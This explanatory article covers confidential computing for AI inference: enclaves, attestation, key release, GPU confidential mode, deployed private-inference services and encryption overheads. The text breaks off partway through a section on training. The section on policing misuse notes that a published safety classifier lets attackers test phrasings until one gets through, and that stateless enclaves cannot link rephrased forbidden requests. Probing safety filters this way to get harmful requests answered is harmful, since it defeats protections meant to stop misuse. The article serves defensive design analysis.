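# Confidential computing for AI inference, and why training, fine-tuning and interpretability need other designs

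## Enclaves, attestation and the four kinds of AI work

Confidential computing keeps data and code secret while a computer is working on them. Ordinary encryption can protect files on disk, and TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts data on the network. But a processor normally needs numbers in plain form to add or multiply them, so the machine decrypts the data into memory. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access can read it there. A customer who rents machines in a cloud therefore has to trust the cloud operator, its staff and anyone who breaks into its systems.

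An enclave, often called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the processor keeps encrypted and whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The usual definition comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Under this definition, an enclave must provide some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use, alter the data or alter the code. Protecting the code matters as much as keeping the data secret, because it lets an outsider trust the result of a computation that ran on somebody else's machine. The consortium insists on hardware because any layer of software can be compromised by the layer below it. For example, an operating system cannot hide anything from a hypervisor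 that controls its memory.

Homomorphic encryption lets a processor compute on data without ever decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for large models. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and 25.3 seconds on eight, just to process a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) with a model of eight billion weights.

### How an enclave starts

In the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these to derive a private key, for signing statements, and a matching public key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that authenticate each chip's public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that the whole scheme fails if the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its certifying keys. Their paper, *Double Blind Evals*, describes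 a pilot in which Google and several evaluation organisations tested a secret model inside an enclave.

When an enclave launches, the chip creates a new encryption key for that enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory and decrypts it when the enclave reads it back. The data are unencrypted only inside the processor, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

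The next step is measurement. The untrusted host machine copies the software image into memory, and the chip computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the image does. Real systems have many layers, so each layer hashes the next before passing control to it: the firmware measures the operating system's kernel, and so on up to the application. This chain matters because the chip's own measurement covers only what was there at launch. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, notes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the host can add pages of memory after start-up and that the attestation report does not reflect their contents. The initial code therefore has to check everything it loads later.

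An outsider can request attestation by sending the chip a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, the measurement, the hardware's state and version, and usually a public key that the enclave has just generated. The outsider checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate and that the measurement matches the expected value. The random number stops the host from replaying an old report. The public key ties the report to the encrypted channel over which the outsider will send secrets. Without it, the host could show a genuine report from one machine while collecting the secrets on another.

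A matching hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it represents. Trask and colleagues therefore rely on reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code into a bit-identical program with the same measurement. If the software has been substituted, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the program and publishing the mismatch.

Secrets enter the enclave only after these checks. The software image sits unencrypted on the host's disk before launch, so the host could read any secret inside it. Owners instead store their secrets encrypted and leave the decryption key with a key server, which gives the key only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked. This step, called key release, lets the enclave in an inference service decrypt the model's weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes such a server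 and notes that the decision about whether an environment is trusted "ultimately rests on the keyserver". Whoever runs the key server must therefore be trusted too, which matters if that is the same cloud company the enclave is supposed to exclude.

### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, enclosed a single process. Developers had to split their application into a trusted and an untrusted half, and the enclaves did not support specialised hardware such as GPUs. Chip makers then moved to the confidential virtual machine, which encloses a whole virtual machine. AMD offers it as SEV-SNP, Intel as TDX and Arm as CCA. Existing applications run in one without changes to their source code. However, this design puts more software inside the boundary, and any part of that software can undo the protection. Some of it comes from the cloud provider. ANSSI found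 in October 2025 that no cloud offering let customers audit the full chain of start-up code in a confidential virtual machine, often because the provider did not make its initial firmware available for review.

Large models run mostly on GPUs, which lie outside the processor's enclave, and anyone who controls the host can access the PCIe bus that connects the two. To address this, NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential mode with the Hopper generation (the H100) and kept it in Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA has published little about the internals, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed them in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components. They stress that the mode also needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor side. The driver in that machine negotiates a shared secret with a small controller on the GPU, and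 the two sides use the secret to derive the session keys that protect traffic on the bus. The GPU also has its own identity key, burned in at manufacture, and signs its own attestation report, so a careful outsider checks one report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU.

Data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU computes on it. According to an article in ACM Queue, hardware firewalls block the CPU and any neighbouring GPU from reaching the protected region of that memory. Without memory encryption, this isolation depends on how hard it is to probe memory that sits in the same package as the chip.

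Links between GPUs were a weak point for a while. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues used did not support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested one at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports both inference and training on eight GPUs of the later Blackwell generation, with encrypted traffic between them. NVIDIA describes its Rubin platform as the first to extend a single trusted environment across a whole rack. Large-scale training depends on this progress far more than running a small chatbot does, because it spreads one computation over many GPUs that constantly exchange data.

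### Inference, training, fine-tuning and interpretability

A language model consists of weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and an architecture, the order in which the computer multiplies and adds them. By mid-2025, the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. When the model processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations, which feed the next layer.

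Inference means answering requests with a finished model. The computer runs the input forward through the layers without changing the weights, and users see only the text or image it returns.

Training produces the weights. The program runs examples through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient for each weight, which is a number showing in which direction and how steeply the error changes with that weight. It then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process many times, so the finished weights depend on the training data and can carry traces of it.

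Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, often private dataset, such as a hospital's records or a company's source code. Engineers may change all the weights, but they frequently train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they add to the unchanged base model.

Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its answers. A researcher might train a simple classifier on a model's activations to see whether the model internally represents a request as harmful, or might add numbers to the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Some methods use gradients to trace which parts of the network contributed to an output. All of this requires white-box access, meaning access to weights, activations or gradients as well as answers. Trask and colleagues report that many safety evaluators also need a model's weights, to probe and steer activations,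 and that most struggle to obtain leading models' weights.

### Who hides what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation. The model owner, who has usually built the model, wants to keep its weights and architecture secret from the other two. The data owner supplies the prompts and wants to keep the prompts and answers secret from the model owner and the service provider. The service provider runs the machines. It has no secrets of its own in the computation, but it wants to be able to assure the others that it cannot read theirs.

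One organisation can fill two of these roles. An AI company that serves its own model on its own computers is both model owner and service provider, so its customers have only one other party to worry about, though that party has every technical advantage. The roles also change when the work goes beyond inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organisation that adapts a base model to proprietary data may count as the model owner. The base model's developer presumably still has weights to protect, so the adapted weights can contain both parties' secrets.

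The usual threat model gives the attacker control of everything outside the enclave, including the host's firmware, operating system and hypervisor, the network, and the storage that contains the encrypted weights. For GPUs, Gu and colleagues add that an attacker may tamper with traffic on the bus, change the GPU's settings or firmware, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another. In a computation with several parties, each party also treats the others as attackers. Enclaves are not designed to prevent a party that controls the host from switching the machine off.

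Sources disagree about how far enclaves protect against attackers who can touch the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts simple physical attacks as in scope, such as reading out memory chips after cutting the power or listening in on a bus, and excludes long and invasive ones, such as work with an electron microscope. ANSSI reports that chip vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The difference matters because the cloud operator, whom the enclave is meant to shut out, has the machine in its building. Trask and colleagues consider the remaining risk small for anyone who believes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer will not collude. ANSSI notes that researchers have regularly circumvented these protections over ten years. It advises against relying on enclaves where the provider may be actively hostile, and recommends them as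 an additional layer of defence elsewhere. The two positions lead to much the same advice for a customer worried about a curious administrator or a neighbour on the same server. They differ on a determined operator with physical access, and there ANSSI's caution seems better supported, since Trask and colleagues' argument assumes that nobody can extract a chip's secrets without the manufacturer's help.

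Even with a perfect enclave, attestation shows which program the machine loaded, not whether that program is harmless. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service, where an administrator could log in and change the code after the outsider has checked the report. A program designed to copy all its data to the outside would also produce a valid attestation. Programs written in good faith have bugs too, and Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, recounts how an attacker exploited a flaw in software inside a commercial provider's enclave in November 2026. Somebody therefore has to read and judge the code, which is feasible only if the code is available, reasonably small and not constantly changing.

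Inference meets these conditions unusually well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch an enclave program that only loads and runs a model. The program contains no secrets, so all parties can inspect it. Because the same program works for different models, it may need few changes over time.

### The limits of the 2025 design and four questions for each use

Under "Limitation of scope" in the same paper, Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic exclude training, fine-tuning on proprietary data and interpretability research, though they note that confidential computing is also relevant to all three. They mention that developers of especially dangerous models might want to train them inside an enclave, so that even the model owner never has the weights in plain form, but they leave the design of such a system to others.

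Commercial services have concentrated on inference too. Cohere sells an encrypted inference service, and Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. The hardware isn't limited to inference, though. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that customers can move any model into a protected enclave without changing code, which is fair as far as running the program goes. But whether the enclave protects the right secrets from the right people depends on what the program does, which varies with the kind of work. Four questions are useful for comparing the kinds.

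1. Who must not see what? In inference, the model owner and the data owner each have a secret, and neither needs to see the other's. An interpretability researcher from outside the company needs to examine the very thing the model owner wants to hide.

2. Is the program fixed before launch? Attestation is most useful when outsiders can study the software in advance. An inference server may run the same code for months, whereas a researcher who is exploring a model writes new code after every result.

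3. What leaves the enclave? An inference service returns an answer to the person who asked for it. A training run delivers weights that the data have shaped, and an interpretability experiment may deliver activations in bulk, from which a recipient might learn something about the weights or the inputs. Such uses need output control, that is, rules enforced inside the enclave on what may leave it and in what form.

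4. How long do the secrets stay inside? An inference service needs a prompt for seconds or minutes. Training a large model can take weeks, and over weeks machines fail. The program has to save its progress outside the enclave in encrypted form, under a key that a replacement enclave can obtain, because the memory key disappears with the enclave that used it.

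## How a confidential inference service works

The loading program that Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch is part of a reference design that hides both the model and the user's prompts. In this design, the enclave obtains the model before any user connects, and each user's device checks the enclave before sending it anything.

### How the enclave gets the model

The model owner encrypts the weights and architecture and puts the ciphertext in ordinary cloud storage. The common technique is envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the model and a second key, kept inside the key server, encrypts the data key. The key server then handles only one short string per model, and the large encrypted file can be stored almost anywhere.

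A program outside the enclave, on the service provider's machine, launches the enclave and opens a tunnel to it. The enclave has no other external connection, so every message to storage, the key server or a user passes through the provider's software. That software can delay or drop messages, but it cannot read the secrets in them as long as both ends encrypt their traffic. Key release then takes five steps.

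1. The enclave generates a fresh private key and a matching public key in its protected memory.
2. It opens a TLS connection to the key server through the tunnel.
3. It sends the key server the encrypted data key, together with an attestation report that contains the new public key.
4. The key server checks the chip's signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. If both are in order, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
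5. The enclave recovers the data key with its private key, then copies in the encrypted model and decrypts it.

Someone who records the whole exchange cannot decrypt the reply, because only the enclave holds the private key. An attacker is more likely to succeed by finding a mistake in the key server's rules. For example, developers can start some enclaves in a debug mode that lets them watch the program run. If the key server accepts reports from such enclaves, it in effect gives the weights to the operator. Security over a model's lifetime also depends on who runs the key server and how it rejects retired enclaves with known flaws.

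### How a user gets an answer

Meta runs one of the best-documented services of this kind. The company's technical paper, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), explains how a phone sends messages to a model in an enclave, for instance to summarize a long group chat.

The phone first collects an anonymous credential, a token that proves the phone is running a genuine WhatsApp client without revealing whose phone it is. It then contacts Meta through Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that places a relay between sender and receiver. The relay, run by Fastly, removes the phone's network address before passing the request on. Meta's load balancer, which spreads requests over many machines, therefore cannot identify the sender when it picks an enclave. This property, called non-targetability, prevents an insider who has broken into one machine from steering a chosen person's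 messages to it.

The phone then asks the enclave for attestation, and the enclave returns a certificate containing a new public key and a report signed by the AMD processor. The WhatsApp app has AMD's root key built in, along with minimum firmware versions and a public key belonging to Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps a log of the software Meta has released. The app uses these to run the usual attestation checks. It also checks that Cloudflare has logged the software and that Meta has not since revoked it. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.

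Otherwise the phone and the enclave agree on a session key that nobody else holds, and the phone encrypts the prompt with it. Inside the enclave, a program called the orchestrator decrypts the request and passes it to one or more models. Some of these run in other enclaves, and the enclaves check each other's attestation before exchanging data. The answer goes back to the phone encrypted in the same way.

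The service stores little of the session, so it has little to erase. The orchestrator has no database, so the phone keeps the conversation and sends the whole history again with each new message. Inference servers often keep some of a model's intermediate results, known as the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the same text when the user's next message arrives. Meta turns off this cache between requests, which slows responses somewhat.

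Logs are a more likely source of leaks. Engineers need them to find faults, and a careless line of code can copy a prompt into a log. Meta's enclaves export free-text log messages only if they match an approved pattern. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the measurement. Unfiltered logs can leave the enclave only during start-up, before it has the keys it needs to receive user data.

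### Hiding the prompts, hiding the model, or both

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping user data secret and keeping the model secret as independent aims, because the model enters the enclave through key release and prompts enter over the user's connection. A service can therefore protect one route without protecting the other.

Key release is enough to keep an AI company's weights from the cloud provider whose machines it rents. Users can connect over ordinary TLS to a server that the cloud provider runs, which decrypts their prompts and forwards them to the enclave. Encryption ends at that server, as it does on most websites, so the provider can read every prompt, even if the server re-encrypts them for the enclave.

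A company may instead run its own model on its own computers and want to assure users that it cannot read their prompts. It has no reason to hide the weights from itself, so it can skip key release, but it still needs prompts to stay encrypted until they are inside the enclave. The user's device can check the attestation itself and encrypt to the enclave's public key, as WhatsApp does, or it can encrypt with a key from a key server that lets only an approved enclave decrypt. Using a key server is simpler for the device, but the user then has to trust whoever sets the server's rules.

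Where the encryption ends matters even if a reputable provider promises not to store prompts. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's own private service, gives an example of the risk. A load balancer that decrypts traffic at the edge of a data centre might log thousands of user requests during a troubleshooting session, even if everyone involved is acting in good faith, and no outsider could tell. If the encryption ends inside the enclave, the same session records only ciphertext.

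End-to-end encryption hides prompts from the service provider but not necessarily from the model owner. If the model owner wrote the program and nobody else can inspect it, the program might send every prompt to the model owner.

### A program that all three parties can accept

The host can read the software image, so a program written for one secret model would expose that model's architecture. The loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose therefore reads both the architecture and the weights as encrypted data. The model owner can release a new model by uploading a new encrypted file, without changing the measurement.

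A generic program is also easier to publish. The model owner needs to know that the program will not leak the weights, and the service provider and the data owner need to know that it will not leak the prompts. If the model owner and the service provider share the source code only with each other, each can protect its own interests, but users have to trust them. If the code is open source, users or their experts can read it too.

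Whoever compiles the source code could add something to the program, so reading the source is not enough. Reproducible builds, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic also prefer, guard against this only if every stage is reproducible, including packaging the program into an enclave image. Where that is impossible, reviewers can analyse the binary with software such as BinDiff and compare it with the source, or the parties can accept a binary from an independent project that has already checked it. The parties should also remove as many outside libraries as they can, since any flaw in those libraries would be inside the enclave.

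Neither method stops a provider from building a special version of the program for one user. With a public log, the user's device refuses to connect unless the log contains the program's hash, so a provider that wants to run a special version has to publish that version's hash. Meta notes, however, that Cloudflare's log is a simple list and not a Merkle tree, which would let outsiders verify that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Users therefore rely on Cloudflare to keep the list honestly.

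In practice, services fall short of the ideal of a public program that rarely changes. Meta plans weekly releases of its base image to pick up fixes to the Linux kernel, and old images expire within weeks. It gives binaries to "eligible researchers", but when a fix is under a confidentiality agreement with a vendor, it may hold the binary back, typically for up to 90 days. It keeps the models and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) private and logs only their hashes. Frequent patches improve security, but they leave reviewers very little time to check each version. To help, Meta logs each component separately so that reviewers can concentrate on what has changed.

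A log also helps only if the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely failure, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed them in its audit of the WhatsApp design. For example, if the host can set an environment variable that turns on extra logging, and the measurement omits that variable, the attestation report will be the same whether or not the extra logging is on.

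### Joining a GPU to the enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring a GPU or other accelerator inside the boundary. The accelerator can have its own confidential mode, or engineers can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave.

In principle, an accelerator with its own confidential mode makes the processor's enclave unnecessary. The user and the model owner could encrypt everything to a key that exists only inside the accelerator, and the host would pass along ciphertext it cannot read. NVIDIA's GPUs still rely on the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the GPU. Meta's virtual machine compares its H100 GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA before using the GPU, and shuts down if they do not match.

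This does not protect the links between H100s, which carry data unencrypted. Meta accepts the risk for some uses, reasoning that the links are very fast and that nobody currently sells equipment for tapping them. It is considering newer GPUs, such as Blackwell.

An enclave can use an accelerator that has no confidential mode if the processor or the hypervisor blocks all other access to it. Engineers can also treat the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave, but this puts an entire operating system inside it. In either case, data cross the bus to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight". It may still be useful when the hardware offers nothing better.

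A service can also keep the GPU outside the enclave. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, in which the provider's ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplications on disguised numbers. Let E be a matrix of activations, with one row per token and d columns, and let W be a matrix of weights. The enclave adds a secret random mask M and sends E + M to the GPU, which returns (E + M)W = EW + MW. To recover EW, the enclave has to subtract MW without knowing W.

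The enclave chooses a matrix P with m rows, where m is smaller than d, and sends it once in advance to the GPU, which returns PW. For each new token, the enclave draws a fresh secret matrix S and uses M = SP as the mask. It can then compute MW as S times PW and subtract it, so the final answer is identical to the original model's. Huang and colleagues report that attacks that recovered over 97.5% of tokens without the mask recovered 1.34% on average with it.

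The mask doesn't hide the activations completely, though. Each of its rows is a combination of the m rows of P, so the mask is zero in the remaining d − m directions. The provider knows P, so it can see that part of the activations unmasked. A larger m exposes less of the activations, but it also gives the enclave more of PW, from which the client's side could work out more about the weights. If m reached d, PW would generally reveal W completely. The low recovery rate suggests that existing attacks don't make good use of the exposed part, but it doesn't guarantee that better attacks would fail. Talaria also assumes that the provider follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it sees, whereas the usual threat model for enclaves lets the provider tamper with everything outside them.

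### Services in operation

The large consumer services aim to hide the prompts but have little reason to hide the weights, because their operators mostly own the models.

Meta began with short tasks such as summaries and writing suggestions. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) announced Incognito Chat, which runs whole conversations with Meta's assistant on the same system, and stated that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". Web search is a partial exception. When a question needs current information, a model inside the enclave writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters derived from a private prompt can leave the enclave. Meta does not link the queries to the user's identity, and it lets users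 see them or switch search off. The system prompts are secret, so outsiders cannot read the instructions that the model follows when it writes the queries.

Google launched a similar service in November 2025 to help phones with tasks such as summarising recordings. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the system discards user data at the end of a session and gives administrators no access, even in an emergency. The models run on Google's own TPU chips, on machines that Google describes as hardened and comparable to a typical enclave. Outsiders can verify less than they can with Meta's service. A phone checks only the first server it contacts, and the servers behind it check one another against Google's internal reference values. Google published hashes of its software and commissioned an outside audit, but at launch it was still planning to let outside experts inspect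 the attestation evidence, so users of the first release depended heavily on Google's own checking.

Apple originally ran its private service only on its own chips in its own data centres. In 2026 it extended the service to Google's cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several precautions beyond the standard design. Attested keys sit in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the code that reads user requests should not expose them. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's leaked key would not be enough to forge it. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all the binaries. These commitments cover user data, and Apple makes no comparable promise to hide the weights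 from Google.

Cohere offers a version for businesses, called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read a customer's prompts or answers, and the trusted software inside the virtual machine is open source, although some firmware from the hardware vendors and the cloud platform is not. Each customer sends requests through a small proxy program that checks the enclave in every session. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the proxy examines the evidence itself on AMD machines, while on Intel machines an Intel service examines it and issues a signed token. Customers using Intel machines therefore have to trust that service as well as the chip.

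NVIDIA's reference architecture is the clearest attempt to meet both aims. It lets an AI developer install a secret model on a customer's own machines. NVIDIA contrasts this with the two usual arrangements, in which the customer either sends its data to the developer's service or downloads a model whose weights anyone can read. In NVIDIA's design, the model arrives encrypted, and a key-release service run by a partner such as Fortanix gives the key only to an approved enclave. The customer controls the network, the logs and where the answers go.

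This reverses the usual positions, because the data owner now has physical control of the machine and the secret at risk is the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks and a malicious software image from the model provider among the threats that the design does not stop. Customers can compensate for a malicious image by blocking its outgoing connections at their own firewall, but the model owner has no equivalent defence against a customer who opens the machine. The architecture is therefore better suited to keeping the model secret from customers who have signed a contract and value their reputation than from a determined thief.

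NVIDIA also asks for less openness than Pattern Labs and Anthropic do. It observes that companies in practice agree on signed software, approved network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys, and reserve source review for more sensitive deployments. That may be enough for two companies with lawyers, but members of the public can't negotiate such terms, so public code and logs matter more to them.

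### Policing misuse without reading the prompts

The main objection to confidential inference is that a provider who cannot see prompts cannot check them for misuse, as AI companies normally do. When Meta announced Incognito Chat, Social Media Today's *Meta adds incognito AI chats to WhatsApp* asked what would happen if people used it to get advice on building a bomb, making drugs or laundering money. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) reports a different concern from Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey. He accepts that questions to an AI should stay private, but worries that disappearing conversations leave no record to investigate when the AI gives harmful advice.

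Gloria Z replies that a service can prevent misuse without collecting anyone's data. The enclave program can pass every prompt and answer through a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise dangerous requests, and refuse when the classifier flags something. It can send doubtful cases to a second private system for a decision, or require proof of age without learning who the user is. Because attestation covers the program, outsiders can confirm that these checks are in place.

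Meta already does some of this. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, audited WhatsApp's message summaries, including an "Output Guard" model that checks the text before the user receives it. Meta's public log also has entries for the thresholds of its integrity checks. Meta designed the system so that the company cannot learn the classifiers' results, even indirectly from the amount of traffic that reaches the classifiers.

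A classifier gives the same result inside an enclave as outside it, so the service can still refuse a single dangerous request immediately. But a provider also studies the attacks that got past its filters and uses them to improve the filters. Without access to prompts, it would have to rely on its own testers, user reports and its less private products. Some misuse is visible only across many requests that are each innocent on their own, or across many accounts that one person controls, and a stateless enclave that receives anonymous credentials cannot connect them. Meta also cannot close the account of someone who keeps rephrasing a forbidden question, because it never learns that the classifier flagged the requests.

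Developers could let the enclave store more data, such as an encrypted count of each user's refused requests. They could also let it send the gravest cases, such as threats to life, to human reviewers. Both changes weaken the promise of privacy, but sending conversations out weakens it more, because privacy then depends on which conversations a rule selects. Users would want to read the rule to check that it is narrow. But if the provider published the classifier that applies it, attackers could test phrasings on their own copy until one got through. Attestation can prove that a secret rule has not changed since its last review, but someone trustworthy still has to review it.

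Checks inside the enclave do not address Woodward's concern, which is about evidence after the event. WhatsApp lets users export a report of what they sent to and received from Private Processing, but the feature is off by default and the report omits messages that are no longer available. The report might help a careful user who received bad medical advice, but it would be of little use to the victim of a crime that someone else planned with the assistant.

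Gloria Z notes that an attestation report alone can't prove to regulators that a company monitors all use of its models, because the report describes one enclave and the same machine could run another without the monitoring filters. Key release can prevent this when the model owner and the service provider are different companies, because the owner can withhold the key from any program that lacks the filters. But a company that holds both the weights and the machines can still load its model wherever it likes.

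## What encryption costs in inference and in training

How much GPU confidential mode slows a model down depends almost entirely on how often data and commands travel between chips, because the mode hardly affects the arithmetic inside a GPU. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested an NVIDIA B300, a Blackwell GPU. With the mode on, it multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, and a chain of 96,000 multiplications took 7,038 milliseconds instead of 7,029. One test of the GPU's memory ran about 9% slower. Asad and Grunseid found that the slightly older B200 drew no extra power, and that the driver reserved only 0.7 of its 183 gigabytes of usable memory.

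### Copies, commands and links

A GPU normally reads the processor's memory directly, but it cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. The driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared staging area, called the bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches and decrypts it. On the B300, this cut the speed of copies to the GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on the B200 and found that adding processor threads did not help, because only about one processor core encrypts for each GPU at a time. Yin and Wang reached 34 gigabytes per second by running several processes, each with its own secure connection to the GPU, but these connections take seconds to set up.

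Confidential mode also encrypts the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which starts a small program there. On a single B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without the mode and 15.7 with it. With eight GPUs in one enclave, a command took about 31 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report a similar jump between one Blackwell GPU and two, which they could not explain.

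GPUs in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between them. Encrypting this traffic on B200s lowered bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and a small message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Verma and Drean found that each exchange between B300s took 10 to 15 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. The delay was almost the same on the older H200, whose NVLink carries data unencrypted, so most of it cannot come from encrypting the link. They suspect the delay comes from the GPU's firmware, which is closed-source.

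Blackwell GPUs also lose the shortcut of having the switches that connect them add up numbers from several GPUs and send back the total. A switch outside the protected boundary cannot read the encrypted numbers, so the GPUs have to pass partial sums among themselves.

Data bound for another machine have to cross a network as well, and current confidential mode makes that route longer still.

### The two parts of the cost in inference

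Asad and Grunseid divide the cost into two parts. The processor pays a fixed toll each time it sends the GPU a command or waits for a copy, and the GPUs pay a toll on the data they exchange with one another. As a rough formula:

extra time per step ≈ (commands per step × extra time per command) + (time spent exchanging data between GPUs × relative slowdown of those exchanges)

Their simplest example has only the first part, because it uses a single GPU. They ran a model of nine billion weights on a B200 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and processed eight requests at once. Each step produced one new token per request and required about 185 commands. At 12 microseconds extra per command, confidential mode should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, so each eight-token step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51,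 an increase of 2.28.

That increase makes such a short step 50% longer. A server handling more simultaneous requests does more arithmetic per step but sends about the same number of commands, so the relative overhead falls. Asad and Grunseid project an overhead of about 15% at normal loads.

The figure of 12 microseconds is less exact than the close match suggests. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per command. Asad and Grunseid advise treating 12 as a minimum. Their test gives stronger evidence of how to avoid the delay. When they recorded the whole step as a CUDA graph, a sequence that the processor can start with a single command, the extra time fell to 0.09 milliseconds. vLLM cannot record everything in one graph, so it still sends 185 commands.

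Commands account for only part of the loss on busier servers. Yin and Wang, whose company Phala sells confidential AI services, ran a 27-billion-weight model on a B300 with 128 simultaneous requests and lost 26% of throughput. Each step took 8.7 milliseconds longer, a far larger delay than in the nine-billion-weight example. Profiling suggested that many small copies were the cause, some of them 44 times slower than normal, but rewriting them barely helped.

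Changing vLLM's schedule did help. vLLM normally prepares the next step while the GPU is still copying back the tokens from the last one. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait for that copy to finish, so the overlap saves no time and adds work. Yin and Wang turned the overlap off with one setting, and the confidential server then came within about 1% of an unencrypted server with the same setting. It was still 9% slower than the unencrypted server with the overlap on.

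Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, another seller of such services, found the same problem in SGLang, a rival to vLLM. An unpatched version lost 34 to 39% of its performance on one B200. NVIDIA's patches move the waiting onto a separate CPU thread so the main program can keep running. With the patches, a 72-billion-parameter model had no measurable loss as the load varied, and lost at most 6.5% when both prompts and answers were long.

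When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption still slows the exchanges between them. Programs often split each layer of a large model across GPUs, which then have to add up their partial results after every layer. The server processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so these sums involve a lot of data, and the GPUs have to wait for it to cross the links. The server then produces the answer one token at a time, so each sum involves very little data, and the GPUs spend most of each step reading their own memory. A long answer therefore spreads the delay from reading the prompt over many steps that encryption barely slows.

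Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 229 billion weights on eight B200s, using prompts of 1,024 tokens. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. The last figure is a little low, as two sets of five repeated runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs the loss was 1.5%, and the server still produced 94% as many tokens as on eight, so splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs wastes throughput as well as GPUs.

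Their headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies to patched software and fairly long answers. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5% for a model of 397 billion weights on its B300 server, with similar patches. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells private inference, found far larger losses with unmodified vLLM on eight B300s. The delay between tokens rose by 118% with one short request and by 49% with 32 long ones. With a server program that NVIDIA had adapted, the delay could rise by as little as 1%.

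All four groups sell confidential computing or the hardware for it, and most of their figures come from single runs. But differences in the software they ran can account for the gap between the low and high figures. A customer who installs an ordinary server program should expect results closer to the high figures.

Faster GPUs do not remove the overhead of confidential computing. The same software lost about 10% of its performance on NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, because the B300 spent less time on arithmetic but no less time on the overhead.

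### Why training loses more

A training step resembles reading a prompt more than writing an answer, because the GPUs process a whole batch of examples at once. If the GPUs split the model's layers, they exchange activations in the forward pass and gradients in the backward pass. If each GPU holds a full copy of the model, they combine their gradients before every update. Either way, the next step has to wait for the exchange, and training has no long run of steps that exchange little data to make up for the delay.

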